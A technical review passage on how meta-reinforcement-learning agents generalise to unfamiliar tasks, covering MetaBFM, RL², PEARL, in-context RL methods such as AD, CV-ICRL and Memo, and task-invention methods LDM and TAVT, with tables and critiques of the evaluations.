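Grigsby and colleagues used a small navigation problem, ColorGrid, to vary the training environments and rewards separately. Each cell of a 9×9 grid has a hidden reward, and the agent has to find the best cell and stay there. Each environment scrambles the cells' labels differently, so when the agent crosses a border, its observed position jumps to an unrelated place. A new reward function changes the cells' rewards. The agents learned from recordings of random movement and had six episodes to adapt.

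The conventional agent, a version of RL², improved with more training environments and reward functions, but it needed many of both to do about as well on new tasks as on its training tasks. In a single environment, the behaviour foundation model adapted to new rewards without having trained on any, but its performance fell sharply with several environments. Once Grigsby and colleagues added the summary of the dynamics, it could adapt in new environments too. By estimating w, the full MetaBFM avoided RL²'s overfitting when there were few training rewards. It also matched RL² when there were many, by following rewards conventionally.

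The size of the gap on new rewards is uncertain because learning from recordings puts RL² at some disadvantage, as Grigsby and colleagues acknowledge. The reason for the gap is clearer. An agent that trains on a limited set of reward functions does best by learning which ones to expect. If training used ten reward functions, there would be at most ten possible best cells, and the fastest strategy would be to identify the function from the first few rewards and go straight to its best cell. A new reward function has its best cell somewhere else about seven times in eight. The agent still receives the rewards as inputs, but it has learned to use them only to choose among the ten functions from training.

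ColorGrid draws its training and test reward functions from the same random process, so the test measures the effect of having seen too few of them. In the Wind experiment, by contrast, the test goals lie in a region that training never covered. The agent moves on a plane in an unknown wind, looking for a goal on a circle around its starting point. Training includes winds in all directions but no goals in the upper-left quarter of the circle. At each step the agent earns e^(−d), where d is its distance from the goal, plus a bonus of 1 at the goal.

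From any position, the agent earns more reward by moving closer to the goal. With the goal 1 unit away, it earns 0.37 at the start, 0.61 after moving half a unit towards the goal, and 0.22 after moving half a unit away. An agent with a general rule for following rewards could easily reach goals in the quarter missing from training. Yet the conventional agent did much worse on those goals than MetaBFM did when estimating w. On goals in the other three quarters, MetaBFM nearly matched the conventional agent.

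However, MetaBFM is slow to estimate the reward. It trained on trials of three episodes, but on the quarter of goals missing from training it kept improving for more than 20. A conventional agent adapts faster to familiar goals because it searches only among the kinds of goals it trained on. MetaBFM's regression also has to rule out unfamiliar goals through experience, which slows it down but allows it to find those goals when they are the right ones.

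### From walking to crouching

The next experiment changes the kind of behaviour the agent has to produce. Grigsby and colleagues trained agents on 10,000 variations of a two-legged walker, with different bodies, motors and floor friction, but always with the same reward for walking forwards. They then tested the agents on new bodies with six rewards:

| Reward | What it pays for |
|---|---|
| Walk | Torso above 1.2 m, forward speed of at least 1 m/s |
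| Stand | Upright, at any speed |
| Run | As for walking, but with a target of 8 m/s |
| Walk backward | Upright, moving backwards at 1 m/s |
| Crouch | Torso between 0.6 and 0.9 m |
| Crouch walk | The same height, moving forwards |

When MetaBFM followed rewards in the same way as the conventional agent, it did about as well on walking, standing and running. On the other three tasks, the conventional agent didn't follow the new reward. MetaBFM adapted to all three by estimating w, and kept improving well beyond the two episodes per trial used in training. On ordinary walking, estimating w worked noticeably worse than following rewards conventionally.

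The reward for walking backwards is zero for moving forwards at 1 m/s, half the maximum for standing still and the maximum for moving backwards at 1 m/s. The conventional agent would therefore have received more reward as soon as it slowed down. But its reward function had been the same in every training task, so nothing in training taught it that a change in reward might require different behaviour, which makes the comparison rather one-sided. A conventional agent trained on several rewards might cope better with crouching, but Grigsby and colleagues didn't test one on the walker.

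Users have to choose MetaBFM's mode by setting α and β, and the best setting depends on whether the new task resembles the training tasks. Grigsby and colleagues note that users may need validation tasks or an automatic rule to choose it. Their results show what each mode can do, but an agent deployed in the wrong mode would perform worse.

### Changing the dynamics alone

In a separate experiment, Grigsby and colleagues tested how much the summary of the dynamics contributes when a simulated humanoid has to copy recorded human movements. Training varied the wind and set gravity between 80% and 120% of normal. The comparison included one controller that had trained without these changes. The figures are errors in the positions of the joints, so lower is better:

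| Controller | Inside the range | Outside the range | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without varied wind and gravity | 117.2 | 194.7 | 66% |
| Trained with varied wind and gravity | 132.7 | 151.6 | 14% |
| The same, with a summary trained to predict the next state | 125.3 | 149.3 | 19% |
| The same, with a summary trained to predict the next state's features | 121.5 | 145.9 | 20% |

Most of the improvement outside the range came from varied training, which reduced the error from 194.7 to 151.6. Adding the better of the two summaries reduced it by only another 5.7 points, about half as much as inside the range. Without a summary, the controller must use movements that work tolerably in every wind, which makes it less accurate inside the range but fairly robust beyond it. Ranking by the last column would place it above both controllers with summaries, even though its error is higher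 than theirs both inside and outside the range.

### A familiar movement for an unfamiliar reward

MetaBFM solved six ML1 tests almost perfectly and matched a conventional agent on ML45's 45 training families. It failed on the five held-out families, whether it followed rewards conventionally or estimated w. Changing how widely it sampled w didn't help there, although wider sampling let it improve steadily over 25 episodes on the training families.

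To test whether the unfamiliar reward was the obstacle, Grigsby and colleagues replaced the usual reward in all 50 families, including the held-out ones, with a simpler one for moving the robot arm's gripper to a hidden point. No training task had used this reward. They counted an attempt as a success if the gripper came within 5 cm of the point. They chose only points near places the gripper had visited while exploring, so the agent had experience of the movements it needed.

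When it estimated w, MetaBFM adapted to the new reward and kept improving well beyond its two training episodes. In its other two modes, its success rate stayed close to chance. MetaBFM can therefore adapt to an unfamiliar reward if it has already learned the required movement. It may do poorly on the held-out families because they require movements it never learned, such as grasping, which other agents also lack. It may also do poorly because their rewards can't be expressed as a weighted sum of its features, in which case no value of w would produce the right behaviour. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

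## Do the agents still learn during an unfamiliar task, or only reuse old behaviour?

RL² and PEARL mostly reuse old behaviour when a new task looks very different from their training tasks. In 2022 experiments on video games and robot-arm tasks, neither did better after long practice than at the start. Transformer agents improve during a trial when the new task is more like their training tasks, and some keep improving for about twice as long as any trial they trained on.

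An agent can score well on a new task without learning during it, because its existing policy may already suit the task. Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated robot arm on ten tasks and tested it on one it had never practised. One of their agents had neither a memory nor a task belief. When the held-out task was pushing a button, this agent succeeded in 63% of attempts before any further training, compared with an average of 61% on its training tasks, so its retained share was 1.04 without any adaptation. On two other held-out tasks, lifting an object and taking the lid off a saucepan, this kind of agent never succeeded.

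### Three checks for adaptation

The simplest check is to score each episode of a trial separately. If the agent learns from experience, later episodes should score higher than the first. Similar scores across episodes don't rule out learning, because VariBAD and RL² can adapt within the first episode. In that case, the improvement appears between the early and late steps of that episode.

Researchers can also erase or freeze the agent's memory and measure how much its score drops. The safest time to erase it is at the start of an episode, because the agent began every training trial with an empty memory. Setting part of the network to zero mid-episode may disrupt the agent for reasons unrelated to the lost information.

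Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, propose a more demanding version. They give the agent the same observation o with two different histories, C and C′, and measure how far apart its action probabilities are:

D( π(· | o, C) ‖ π(· | o, C′) )

D is any measure of distance between two probability distributions. A large distance alone doesn't show that the agent is learning. If C comes from the current task and C′ from another, the agent should also earn more reward with C than with C′.

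A third way to test for learning is to compare the agent with one trained on the same tasks but unable to adapt. In Grooten and colleagues' racing experiments, an agent like this did nearly as well as SPARC on some tracks, so memory explains little of SPARC's score on those tracks. The comparison works only if both agents were trained properly. For example, RL² did worse than agents without memory in 2018 largely because it was hard to train.

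An invented example shows why the average score over a trial isn't enough. Two agents attempt a new task for five episodes, with these success rates:

| Agent | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 | Episode 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 10% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| B, memory erased before each episode | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

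Only B learns during the trial. If a third agent without memory also scored 50%, B would seem from the means to gain nothing from its memory, even though memory raises its score by 60 points by the fourth episode. The means also depend on when the test stops. If B stayed at 70% for another five episodes, its mean would rise to 60%, while A's would still be 50%.

### Fine-tuning against meta-RL

In image classification, researchers had found that ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning could match more complicated meta-learning methods. Mandi and colleagues suspected that meta-learning still seemed to beat this simpler approach in reinforcement learning only because researchers tested it on variations of the training tasks. They compared three meta-RL agents with an agent that learns one policy for all the training tasks and then continues ordinary reinforcement learning on a new task.

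The meta-RL agents were RL², PEARL and Reptile. Reptile is a gradient-based learner similar to MAML. It takes a few gradient steps on one training task at a time, then moves its starting weights part of the way towards the weights those steps produced.

| Benchmark | Training tasks | Held-out tasks | Practice on each held-out task | Meta-RL agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procgen | 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels of the game CoinRun | 20 levels | 2 million steps | RL², Reptile |
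| RLBench | 10 robot-arm tasks | 1 task, in five different splits | Practice after 0, 1 or 2 demonstrations | PEARL, Reptile |
| Atari | Up to 10 games | 5 games | 100,000 steps | PEARL, Reptile |

RL² and PEARL were never compared in the same test because RL² needs an underlying algorithm that learns from fresh experience, while PEARL needs one that learns from stored experience. The benchmarks also differ in how unfamiliar the held-out tasks are. CoinRun's levels vary only in colours and layout, so a new level is close to another sample from the training distribution, whereas two Atari games may have almost nothing in common.

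On CoinRun, fine-tuning gave the best results for every number of training levels. Reptile also improved with practice, though less, and RL² didn't improve. Poor training can't always explain why, because RL²'s average reward on its training levels was close to the multi-task agent's when there were 1,000 levels (7.7 against 8.0) and 10,000 levels (7.8 against 7.5). RL² was clearly behind only with 100 levels, where it earned 4.7 and the multi-task agent earned 9.7.

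On RLBench, fine-tuning the multi-task agent worked about as well as Reptile and much better than PEARL. PEARL started level with both and then stayed where it was. Mandi and colleagues conclude that its useful performance came from pretraining. (They published these test results as learning curves, which show the pattern more clearly than the exact size of the gaps.)

Their explanation is that the training tasks looked so different that PEARL could identify each one from a single image of the table. The encoder therefore had little need to learn anything from experience that would help with a new task. In an easier test, where the tasks involved buttons of different colours, PEARL did adapt to new tasks. The same explanation may apply to RL² on CoinRun, since an agent that can see the obstacles ahead has little to gain from remembering its previous attempt.

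PEARL also failed to adapt on Atari, although it kept updating its task belief for all 100,000 steps. Fine-tuning wasn't very successful there either, since agents trained from scratch did about as well. But when Mandi and colleagues fine-tuned PEARL's weights on three of the held-out games, it improved about as much as the fine-tuned multi-task agent. The weights were evidently a usable starting point, but PEARL did not benefit from them when it updated only its task belief.

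### Did fine-tuning get too much practice?

Mandi and colleagues conclude that on truly different tasks, multi-task pretraining with fine-tuning performs at least as well as meta-RL, is simpler, and takes less compute to train. They want it to become a standard baseline. They acknowledge that ten training tasks may be too few for any method to learn what it needs.

One objection to fine-tuning is that meta-RL is meant to work within a few episodes. Ten episodes of 500 steps on Meta-World amount to 5,000 steps, whereas the fine-tuned agents had 100,000 steps on each Atari game and 2 million on each CoinRun level. A robot that has to open an unfamiliar door within ten attempts can't use a method that needs 2 million steps.

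This is a good reason not to treat fine-tuning as a replacement for meta-RL, but it doesn't explain why RL² and PEARL didn't improve on the held-out tasks, since they had the same number of steps.

On CoinRun, though, the equal step budgets may have favoured fine-tuning. Mandi and colleagues ran 256 copies of the game in parallel, so each copy accounted for only about 7,800 of the 2 million steps. Fine-tuning learns from all the copies together. If each copy of RL² had its own hidden state, as is usual, it could learn only from its own 7,800 steps. That would be a real disadvantage, but 7,800 steps should still be plenty for an agent that is supposed to learn in a few episodes.

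### Four new types of gridworld task

Many researchers now call adaptation with frozen weights in-context reinforcement learning, especially when the agent is a transformer that adapts through its stored history. One common method, algorithm distillation (AD), trains a transformer on recordings of ordinary agents as they learn. The transformer is trained to predict each action from what came before it in the recording. Because the recorded agents improve over time, the transformer learns to follow mediocre play with better play.

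Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, found that AD's returns can drop sharply after an unlucky episode and recover slowly. Their agent, CV-ICRL, adds a prediction of its own performance to every step of the history. It trains by minimising

−log π(a | s, C) + λ · (v(s, C) − J)²

The first term rewards the network for predicting the recorded action a from the state s and the history C. In the second term, v is the network's prediction and J is the recorded agent's average return at that stage of its learning. λ sets the weight of the second term. On a new task, the agent adds its own predictions to the history.

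Zhang and colleagues trained one agent on six types of task in Minigrid, a set of small grid worlds in which the agent sees only a 7×7 area. They then tested it on four other types:

| New task type | AD, success | AD, average return | CV-ICRL, success | CV-ICRL, average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross lava in a larger room | 100% | 0.637 | 100% | 0.809 |
| Fetch a key, open a door, reach a goal (6×6) | 90% | 0.447 | 100% | 0.759 |
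| The same in a larger room (8×8) | 100% | 0.438 | 100% | 0.630 |
| Find a goal in one of four rooms | 75% | 0.108 | 65% | 0.190 |

AD has a 75% success rate in the four rooms, but its average return there is only 0.108 out of a maximum of 1. "Success" therefore probably means that the agent solved the task at least once.

These task types are new, but three of them are close to the training tasks. The lava task is a harder version of two training types. The key tasks combine unlocking doors and walking to a goal, which the agent had practised in separate training tasks. Remembering where the goal was should help most in the four-room task, which requires the most searching, but both agents had their lowest scores on it.

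The published results don't show how much of CV-ICRL's score comes from improvement during the trial. Zhang and colleagues report that returns rise from early to later episodes on the four new types, but they show this only as curves, without first-episode scores. They also don't compare CV-ICRL with an agent without memory on these types. In separate experiments on new layouts of the six training types, the average return over the whole trial was within 0.02 of the return in the last episode, so any improvement there must have happened early.

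Rising returns are also weaker evidence of learning for this kind of agent than for RL². The recordings it imitates begin with poor play and end with good play, so its play might improve during a trial even if it learned nothing about the new task. This effect may be stronger in CV-ICRL's Minigrid tests, because the value written into the history is the highest prediction so far and can never go down.

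Zhang and colleagues did interfere with those values, on two of the training types. These are the average returns:

| Value added to the history | Wall-crossing task | Blocked-door task |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.942 | 0.936 |
| Fixed at its first value | 0.286 | 0.241 |
| Always zero | 0.090 | 0.097 |

The agent depends on the values. But in the recordings, low values accompany bad play, so a row of zeros may prompt the network to play badly. A more informative test would keep the values high and replace the rest of the history with experience from a different task, as Run and Ding's comparison requires. If the return stayed high, the agent would not be relying on anything it had learned about the current task.

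### Longer delays and larger scales

Even an agent that learns during a trial may stop learning when the trial lasts longer than any in training. A related problem arises when the agent must remember something for longer than it did in training. Faulkner, Hansen and colleagues (2019) at DeepMind built 13 tasks to study this memory problem in *Generalization of Reinforcement Learners with Working and Episodic Memory*. The tasks, which include spotting the difference between two rooms and finding the way back to a hidden goal, test agents with memory in general, not only meta-RL agents.

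Each task has four sizes. The agents train on the small and large versions, then are tested on a medium one (interpolation) and an extra-large one (extrapolation). Size can mean the length of a delay, the number of objects or the width of an arena. In one task, the agent compares two images separated by a delay. It trains with delays of 2 to 8 and 64 to 128 seconds, then is tested with medium delays of 16 and 32 seconds and extra-large delays of 130 to 250 seconds.

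The best agent combines a recurrent network with a table of past experiences. At every step it writes what it sees and its hidden state into the table, then retrieves the entries most similar to the present situation. It also practises predicting what it will see next. Average scores are on a scale where a random agent gets 0 and a human 100:

| Agent | Training | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
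| Recurrent network, table and prediction | 92.9 | 56.2 | 52.6 |
| Recurrent network and table | 78.7 | 50.0 | 45.8 |
| Recurrent network only | 73.0 | 40.2 | 35.6 |
| No memory | 33.9 | 23.0 | 19.7 |

Most of the drop in performance already appears at interpolation. The interpolation and extrapolation tests both change colours, images or goal positions as well as size, so size alone doesn't explain this drop. Only the further drop from interpolation to extrapolation isolates the effect of size, and it is 3 to 5 points for each agent. The agent without memory loses 3.3 points at this step, so some of the further drop is unrelated to memory.

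A large effect that is not visible in these averages appears in one task that resembles learning within a trial. The agent sees a series of pictures, each paired with a direction, and has to look in that direction when the picture returns. Training episodes have 50 rounds. The recurrent network on its own earned 67% of the possible reward in training and 68% in 40-round episodes with new pictures, but only 43% in 75-round episodes. The best agent earned at least 99% in all three. New pictures did not hurt performance, and longer episodes hurt only the agent that had to store everything in its hidden state.

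Faulkner and colleagues also measured improvement within an episode. When the agent searches for a hidden goal, it restarts from a random place each time it reaches the goal. Successful agents reached the goal faster on each return, so they had learned where it was.

### Trials longer than in training

*Memo* (Gupta, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) provides a clearer test of longer trials. Its agents search simulated homes for objects such as a banana or a box of crackers. The objects stay in place throughout a trial, so an agent that remembers what it has passed can find later targets faster. Training trials lasted 4,096 steps, while test trials lasted 32,000 steps and took place in 12 homes the agents had never seen.

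One agent was a transformer with access to its whole history. The other, Memo, condensed every 256 steps into 32 vectors and could access only those summaries and the most recent steps. Both kept improving up to about 10,000 steps, roughly 2.5 times the length of a training trial, and then got worse. A transformer without access to earlier episodes did much worse than either, which confirms that the first two were using what they had learned about the home.

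The later decline doesn't seem to come from a shortage of useful memories. When Gupta and colleagues limited Memo to its most recent summaries, covering about 6,000 steps, its performance held steady to the end and was slightly better than with the full set. Memo's memory normally grows to about 4,000 summary vectors by the end of a test trial, compared with 512 in a training trial, and the network never learned to handle so many. The ordinary transformer's performance, however, fell sharply once it began to discard old steps.

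Longer training trials helped both the ordinary transformer and Memo. After further training with trials of 16,384 steps, the transformer kept its performance for at least twice that length, which covers the whole test. Memo declined slightly after about 1.5 times the training length but still reached a higher peak. Similarly, *From Player to Master* (2026) reports that language-model agents trained on five-turn sequences of repeated games pulled further ahead of those trained on two-turn sequences as play went on.

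These results mainly concern agents running for longer than they did in training. Memo's test homes were new, but the kinds of objects were familiar and the task was the same. MetaBFM gives some evidence that an agent can also keep improving past its training length on unfamiliar goals and rewards, but only when it estimates the reward function separately.

A longer history doesn't help if the agent can't interpret it. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tests agents that must work out how an unfamiliar partner behaves. In one of the hardest settings, AD scored −7.9 with a history of 500 steps and −8.8 with 2,000. Another transformer agent, DPT, improved from −15.9 to −8.7, but that only brought it level with AD. Extending the history to 10,000 steps improved scores only modestly further.

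An agent may not learn to use its history if training doesn't require it. *ReLIC* (2024) introduced the full-history transformer that Gupta and colleagues used for comparison. It reports that agents learned to use past experience only when the training data were too varied to memorise. For its house-search task, this required many different arrangements of objects in each home.

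## Which part of the agent fails, and does training on invented tasks repair it?

An agent can fail on an unfamiliar task because its encoder summarizes its experience incorrectly, or because its policy responds poorly to the encoder's output. There is evidence for both. One remedy is to train the agent on invented tasks, which researchers create by mixing what it has learned about its real ones. This works well when the unfamiliar task lies between the training tasks or just beyond them, but on held-out families of robot-arm tasks it has added only about 2 to 7 percentage points to success rates.

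### Two places where adaptation can break down

When Lee and Chung introduced LDM (latent dynamics mixture), they argued that encoders don't generalise well to unfamiliar experience, and that a policy can't interpret a kind of task belief it has never trained on, even if the belief is correct.

Suppose the running robot trained on target speeds of 1 to 2 m/s and now has a target of 3 m/s. If the encoder fails, the task belief might be 2 m/s, and the policy correctly makes the robot run at that speed. If the policy fails, the task belief might correctly be 3 m/s, but the policy has never received that input and makes the robot run at 2 m/s. The robot loses one point per step in both cases, so we can't tell from its score which part failed.

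### Goals in cells that never held one

Lee and Chung's simplest test is a 7×7 grid with a hidden goal. In training, the goal is in one of 18 cells, some in a band near the starting corner and the rest along the two far edges. At test time, it is in one of the 27 cells between them. The agent gets four episodes of 30 steps, enough to visit every cell by the end of the second episode. Each step that reaches the goal or stays there earns 1, and every other step earns −0.1. An agent that never finds the goal scores −3 per episode, while one that walks straight to a goal eight steps away scores 22.3.

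A Bayes-optimal agent with the training prior starts with a belief of 1/18 for each training cell. Lee (2023), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Imaginary Tasks*, works through the belief updates on a smaller grid. After a reward r, the belief that the goal is in cell i becomes

b′(i) = P(r | i) · b(i) / Σₖ P(r | k) · b(k)

Each time the agent enters a training cell and finds nothing, its belief in that cell drops to 0 and its belief in each remaining cell rises, first to 1/17, then to 1/16, and so on. In a test task, all 18 training cells are empty. When the agent rules out the last one, or crosses the goal by chance before then, the formula for its beliefs becomes 0/0. The same would happen to the running robot with a target outside its training range.

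Lee and Chung pointed out that the agent could then search the cells it hadn't visited, but they thought an agent trained only on the 18 cells was unlikely to do this efficiently. RL² and VariBAD both reached the best possible return on the training goals by the fourth episode. VariBAD failed on most of the test goals. RL² did well on them early in training, but its test return fell as it specialised in the 18 training cells.

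The encoder misinterpreting experience can't fully explain the failures on this grid. An agent that never enters the goal cell receives no reward that its encoder could misinterpret. It fails because its policy, which controls the search, doesn't lead it to the goal.

### How LDM invents tasks

LDM's acting agent is much like RL². A second encoder, with a decoder, learns to predict rewards as in VariBAD. This second pair has no influence on the agent's actions and serves only to invent tasks:

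1. Fourteen copies of the agent each practise a training task, and the second encoder turns each copy's experience into a task belief m.
2. Random weights combine the 14 beliefs into one imaginary belief m̂.
3. Two more copies act in real training environments, but the decoder replaces each real reward with the one it predicts from m̂.
4. The agent learns from all 16 copies, while the second encoder and the decoder learn only from the 14 real tasks.

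The mixing formula is

m̂ = α₁m₁ + α₂m₂ + … + αₙmₙ, with αᵢ = β·dᵢ − (β − 1)/n

The numbers d₁ to dₙ are drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters set to 1, so every set of n non-negative numbers that add up to 1 is equally likely. The weights α also add up to 1 for any β, since β − (β − 1) = 1.

For a calculation by hand, take two half-cheetah tasks with target speeds of 0.25 and 3.25 m/s, and suppose the belief is simply the target speed. (LDM's real beliefs for this robot contain five numbers.)

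| Random draw d | Weights, β = 1 | Imaginary speed | Weights, β = 2 | Imaginary speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 | 1.45 m/s | 0.7, 0.3 | 1.15 m/s |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.9 | 2.95 m/s | −0.3, 1.3 | 4.15 m/s |

With β = 1, every imaginary speed lies between the two real ones, but with β = 2 a weight can be negative, so the imaginary speed can fall outside their range. Given a belief of 1.45 m/s, a good decoder would produce the reward −|v − 1.45|, which no training task used.

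The decoder also receives the state. In the grid, the 27 test cells never give a reward during training, so the decoder can learn to predict no reward there, whatever the belief. Every imaginary task would then have its goal in a familiar cell. LDM prevents this with dropout, which sets a random part of an input to zero during training. On the grid, it drops 70% of the decoder's state input but none of the belief, so the decoder has to rely on the belief to predict the reward. Some imaginary tasks then reward the agent for entering test cells.

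Without dropout, LDM did only slightly better than RL² on the test goals. With 90% dropout, the decoder became hard to train and the results got worse again.

### What LDM gains

On average, LDM reached 19 of the 27 test goals. In one example Lee and Chung illustrate, the agent first checks the training cells, then searches the others, and from the second episode on walks directly to the goal. It learned to keep searching when the goal was in none of the training cells, although no real training task required this.

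They then tested three tasks with simulated robots:

| Task | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Ant direction | 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | 45°, 135°, 225°, 315° |
| Ant goal | 0–1 or 2.5–3 units from the start | 1.75 units from the start |
| Half-cheetah speed | 0–0.5 or 3–3.5 m/s | 0.75, 1.25, 1.75, 2.25, 2.75 m/s |

LDM had higher test returns than RL² and VariBAD on all three. The oracle, a version of VariBAD trained on the training and test tasks together, had the highest returns in every case. VariBAD's design can therefore handle the test tasks, but it needs to have trained on them, since the ordinary version generalised poorly. Lee and Chung plot the returns without listing them, so the ranking is clearer than the margins. In these tasks the reward at every step carries information about the target, and LDM did almost as well in the first episode as in the last.

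The benefit of imaginary tasks can fade during training. On the half-cheetah, LDM's test return rose above that of RL² and then declined as the real tasks came to dominate the policy's updates. With only two of the 16 copies on imaginary tasks, the return soon fell to RL²'s level. With five, the agent had trouble learning the real tasks, and Lee and Chung settled on four.

Choosing β involves a similar compromise. In a second version of the grid, the outer training cells were further in, so some test goals lay beyond all the training goals. Raising β improved returns on those outer goals but lowered them on the goals between the training goals. The ant-goal task needed β = 2 even though its test goals lie between the training goals. A mixture of 14 goals in random directions tends to land near the starting point, at about 0.37 times the goals' typical distance from it with β = 1 and 0.56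 times with β = 2.

Lee and Chung compared these settings by their returns on the test tasks. Someone preparing an agent for unknown tasks couldn't make that comparison and would have to guess how far beyond the training tasks to go.

### TAVT: inventing physics as well as rewards

In *Task-Aware Virtual Training*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) identified two weaknesses in LDM. Its imaginary tasks often misrepresent the tasks they are meant to represent, and they never vary in physics because the decoder generates only rewards. Their agent, TAVT, builds on PEARL and is designed to correct both.

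TAVT starts by measuring how much two training tasks i and j differ:

d(i, j) = E[ |Rᵢ(s, a) − Rⱼ(s, a)| + η · W₂(Pᵢ, Pⱼ) ]

The average is over stored states and actions. R is a task's reward, P is its distribution over next states, W₂ is the Wasserstein distance (a measure of how far apart two distributions are), and η sets how much the physics counts. The encoder is trained to place the beliefs for tasks i and j exactly this far apart. For target speeds of 1.0 and 1.4 m/s, the rewards differ by 0.4 when the robot runs slower than 1.0 m/s or faster than 1.4 m/s, and by less in between. Tasks with similar speeds therefore get similar beliefs, and a mixture of two beliefs should represent a sensible speed.

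TAVT then mixes the beliefs of two or three training tasks with LDM's formula, using β = 2. For each stored state and action, its decoder predicts both the reward and the next state in the imaginary task. Two additional training objectives keep these predictions realistic:

- When the encoder processes the invented experience, its output should match the mixed belief that produced it.
- A second network learns to distinguish invented experience from real experience, and the decoder trains to make the two indistinguishable.

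Errors in the predicted next states caused the critic to overestimate returns. In the tests with changed physics, Kim and colleagues therefore blended each prediction with the next state stored from a real training task:

s′ = 0.1 × predicted state + 0.9 × stored state

If a hopper's torso is actually at 1.00 m and the decoder predicts 0.90 m, the policy trains on 0.99 m. This setting worked best of those tested, but it means the policy still trains on mostly real physics.

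TAVT also explores differently from PEARL, switching to a new mixed belief every 20 steps on these robots instead of once per episode. In the ant-goal task, it explored a much larger area this way. PEARL failed to reach even the training goals there, so TAVT's lead on the test goals isn't due only to better generalisation.

Kim and colleagues reused Lee and Chung's three robot tasks and added three more. In one of the new tasks, the ant trains on directions of 0° and 90° and is tested at 45°, 135° and 315°. In the other two, the hopper and the walker train with a body mass of either up to 0.5 times normal or 3 to 3.5 times normal, and are tested at five masses from 0.75 to 2.75 times normal.

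TAVT had the highest test returns overall. On half-cheetah speed, ant goal and walker mass, its returns were close to those of agents that had trained on the test tasks too. It also performed well in the two-direction ant task, where two of the three test directions lie outside the training range and the other agents struggled. LDM failed to adapt in both mass tests, which Kim and colleagues attribute to its reward-only imaginary tasks. The mass tests show that TAVT can adapt to bodies with masses between the light and heavy ones used in training, but neither test includes a body heavier than all those in training.

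### Robot-arm goals a few centimetres away

Kim and colleagues also tested two ML1 families, in which the robot arm has to reach a point or push an object to one. They divided the box of possible goals into 5×5×5 smaller boxes. In the inner test, agents train on goals in the outer layer and are tested on the central 3×3×3 block. In the outer test, these roles are reversed. The table gives success rates:

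| Test | RL² | PEARL | VariBAD | LDM | TAVT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, same goals in training and test | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Reach, inner goals | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Reach, outer goals | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Push, same goals in training and test | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Push, inner goals | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
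| Push, outer goals | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.92 |

"Same goals" here means goals from the same region. TAVT had the highest score in every row, though it tied with RL² on ordinary pushing and with the transformer agent AMAGO on inner pushing goals. RL² fell most steeply, from 0.98 to 0.38 when the pushing goals moved outwards.

LDM's invented tasks made little difference in the four tests with new goal regions. Its average success rate was 0.79, compared with 0.78 for VariBAD, which doesn't invent tasks. Inventing tasks therefore can't by itself explain TAVT's higher scores. Either the quality of the invented tasks matters, or much of TAVT's advantage comes from its encoder and exploration.

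The outer test goals are also very close to the training range. By the published dimensions of the box, every test goal is within about 3.4 cm of the training block for reaching, and 2.2 cm for pushing. Since Meta-World usually allows an error of a few centimetres, an agent that aimed for the nearest training goal might often pass. RL² still scores low, so agents can fail even this close to their training range, but TAVT's high scores don't show that it would succeed on goals much further away.

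### Do the gains show which part had failed?

LDM's improvement doesn't show which part fails, because imaginary tasks train both the policy and the acting agent's encoder. Lee and Chung still argue that the policy is the weaker part. When they plotted the output of LDM's second encoder, the beliefs for the test goals fell between those for the inner and outer training goals, even though this encoder hadn't trained on test or imaginary tasks. But it had trained with dropout, and the agent doesn't use it to act. RL² couldn't train stably with the same dropout on its own inputs.

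Kim and colleagues judged LDM's encoder less favourably on the same ant-goal task. In their plots, existing agents either scattered the test goals or failed to arrange them by angle, while TAVT arranged them by both distance and angle. The disagreement may come partly from the plots, because both groups used t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions and can distort the distances between points.

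TAVT's component tests are more informative. On half-cheetah speed and walker mass, Kim and colleagues removed one component at a time:

- Without any imaginary tasks, TAVT's returns fell significantly, so better beliefs weren't enough on their own.
- With imaginary tasks but only LDM's simpler way of training the encoder and decoder, returns also fell significantly, so practice on imaginary tasks wasn't enough either.

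This suggests that both parts had been limiting performance. It isn't a clean separation, since imaginary experience also helps to train TAVT's encoder.

Changing only one part of the agent gives clearer evidence. Some evidence about the encoder comes from MIER, which beat PEARL at unfamiliar speeds and directions even before it retrained its policy. Jia and co-authors, working with recorded data, trained their agent on examples designed to make it misidentify the task. They report more robust task identification and satisfactory results outside the training distribution.

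Nakhaei and colleagues trained the encoder to capture how a task's compressed states change over time, which significantly improved first-attempt performance on unfamiliar tasks. It also improved performance on tasks from the training distribution, so it may just have made the agent better overall. The agent's scores stayed close to the training level when new tasks fell between the training tasks, and dropped further when new tasks fell outside their range. An agent can therefore do better at interpolation than at extrapolation without training on invented tasks.

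The best evidence that the policy fails comes from the racing oracle, which received each unseen car's exact specifications but still did worse than a policy without memory on two of three tracks. However, a learned network compressed the specifications before they reached the policy, so part of the failure could come from that compression.

### Can invented tasks prepare an agent for a new family?

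Mixing a reaching task with a pushing task doesn't obviously produce a third kind of task. Lee, Cho and Sung (2023) tried to solve this in *Parameterizing Non-Parametric Meta-Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Subtask Decomposition* by mixing smaller pieces of tasks. For example, moving an object by hand consists of gripping and placing, while sweeping it into a hole consists of gripping and pushing. An agent that knows these pieces could practise new combinations of them.

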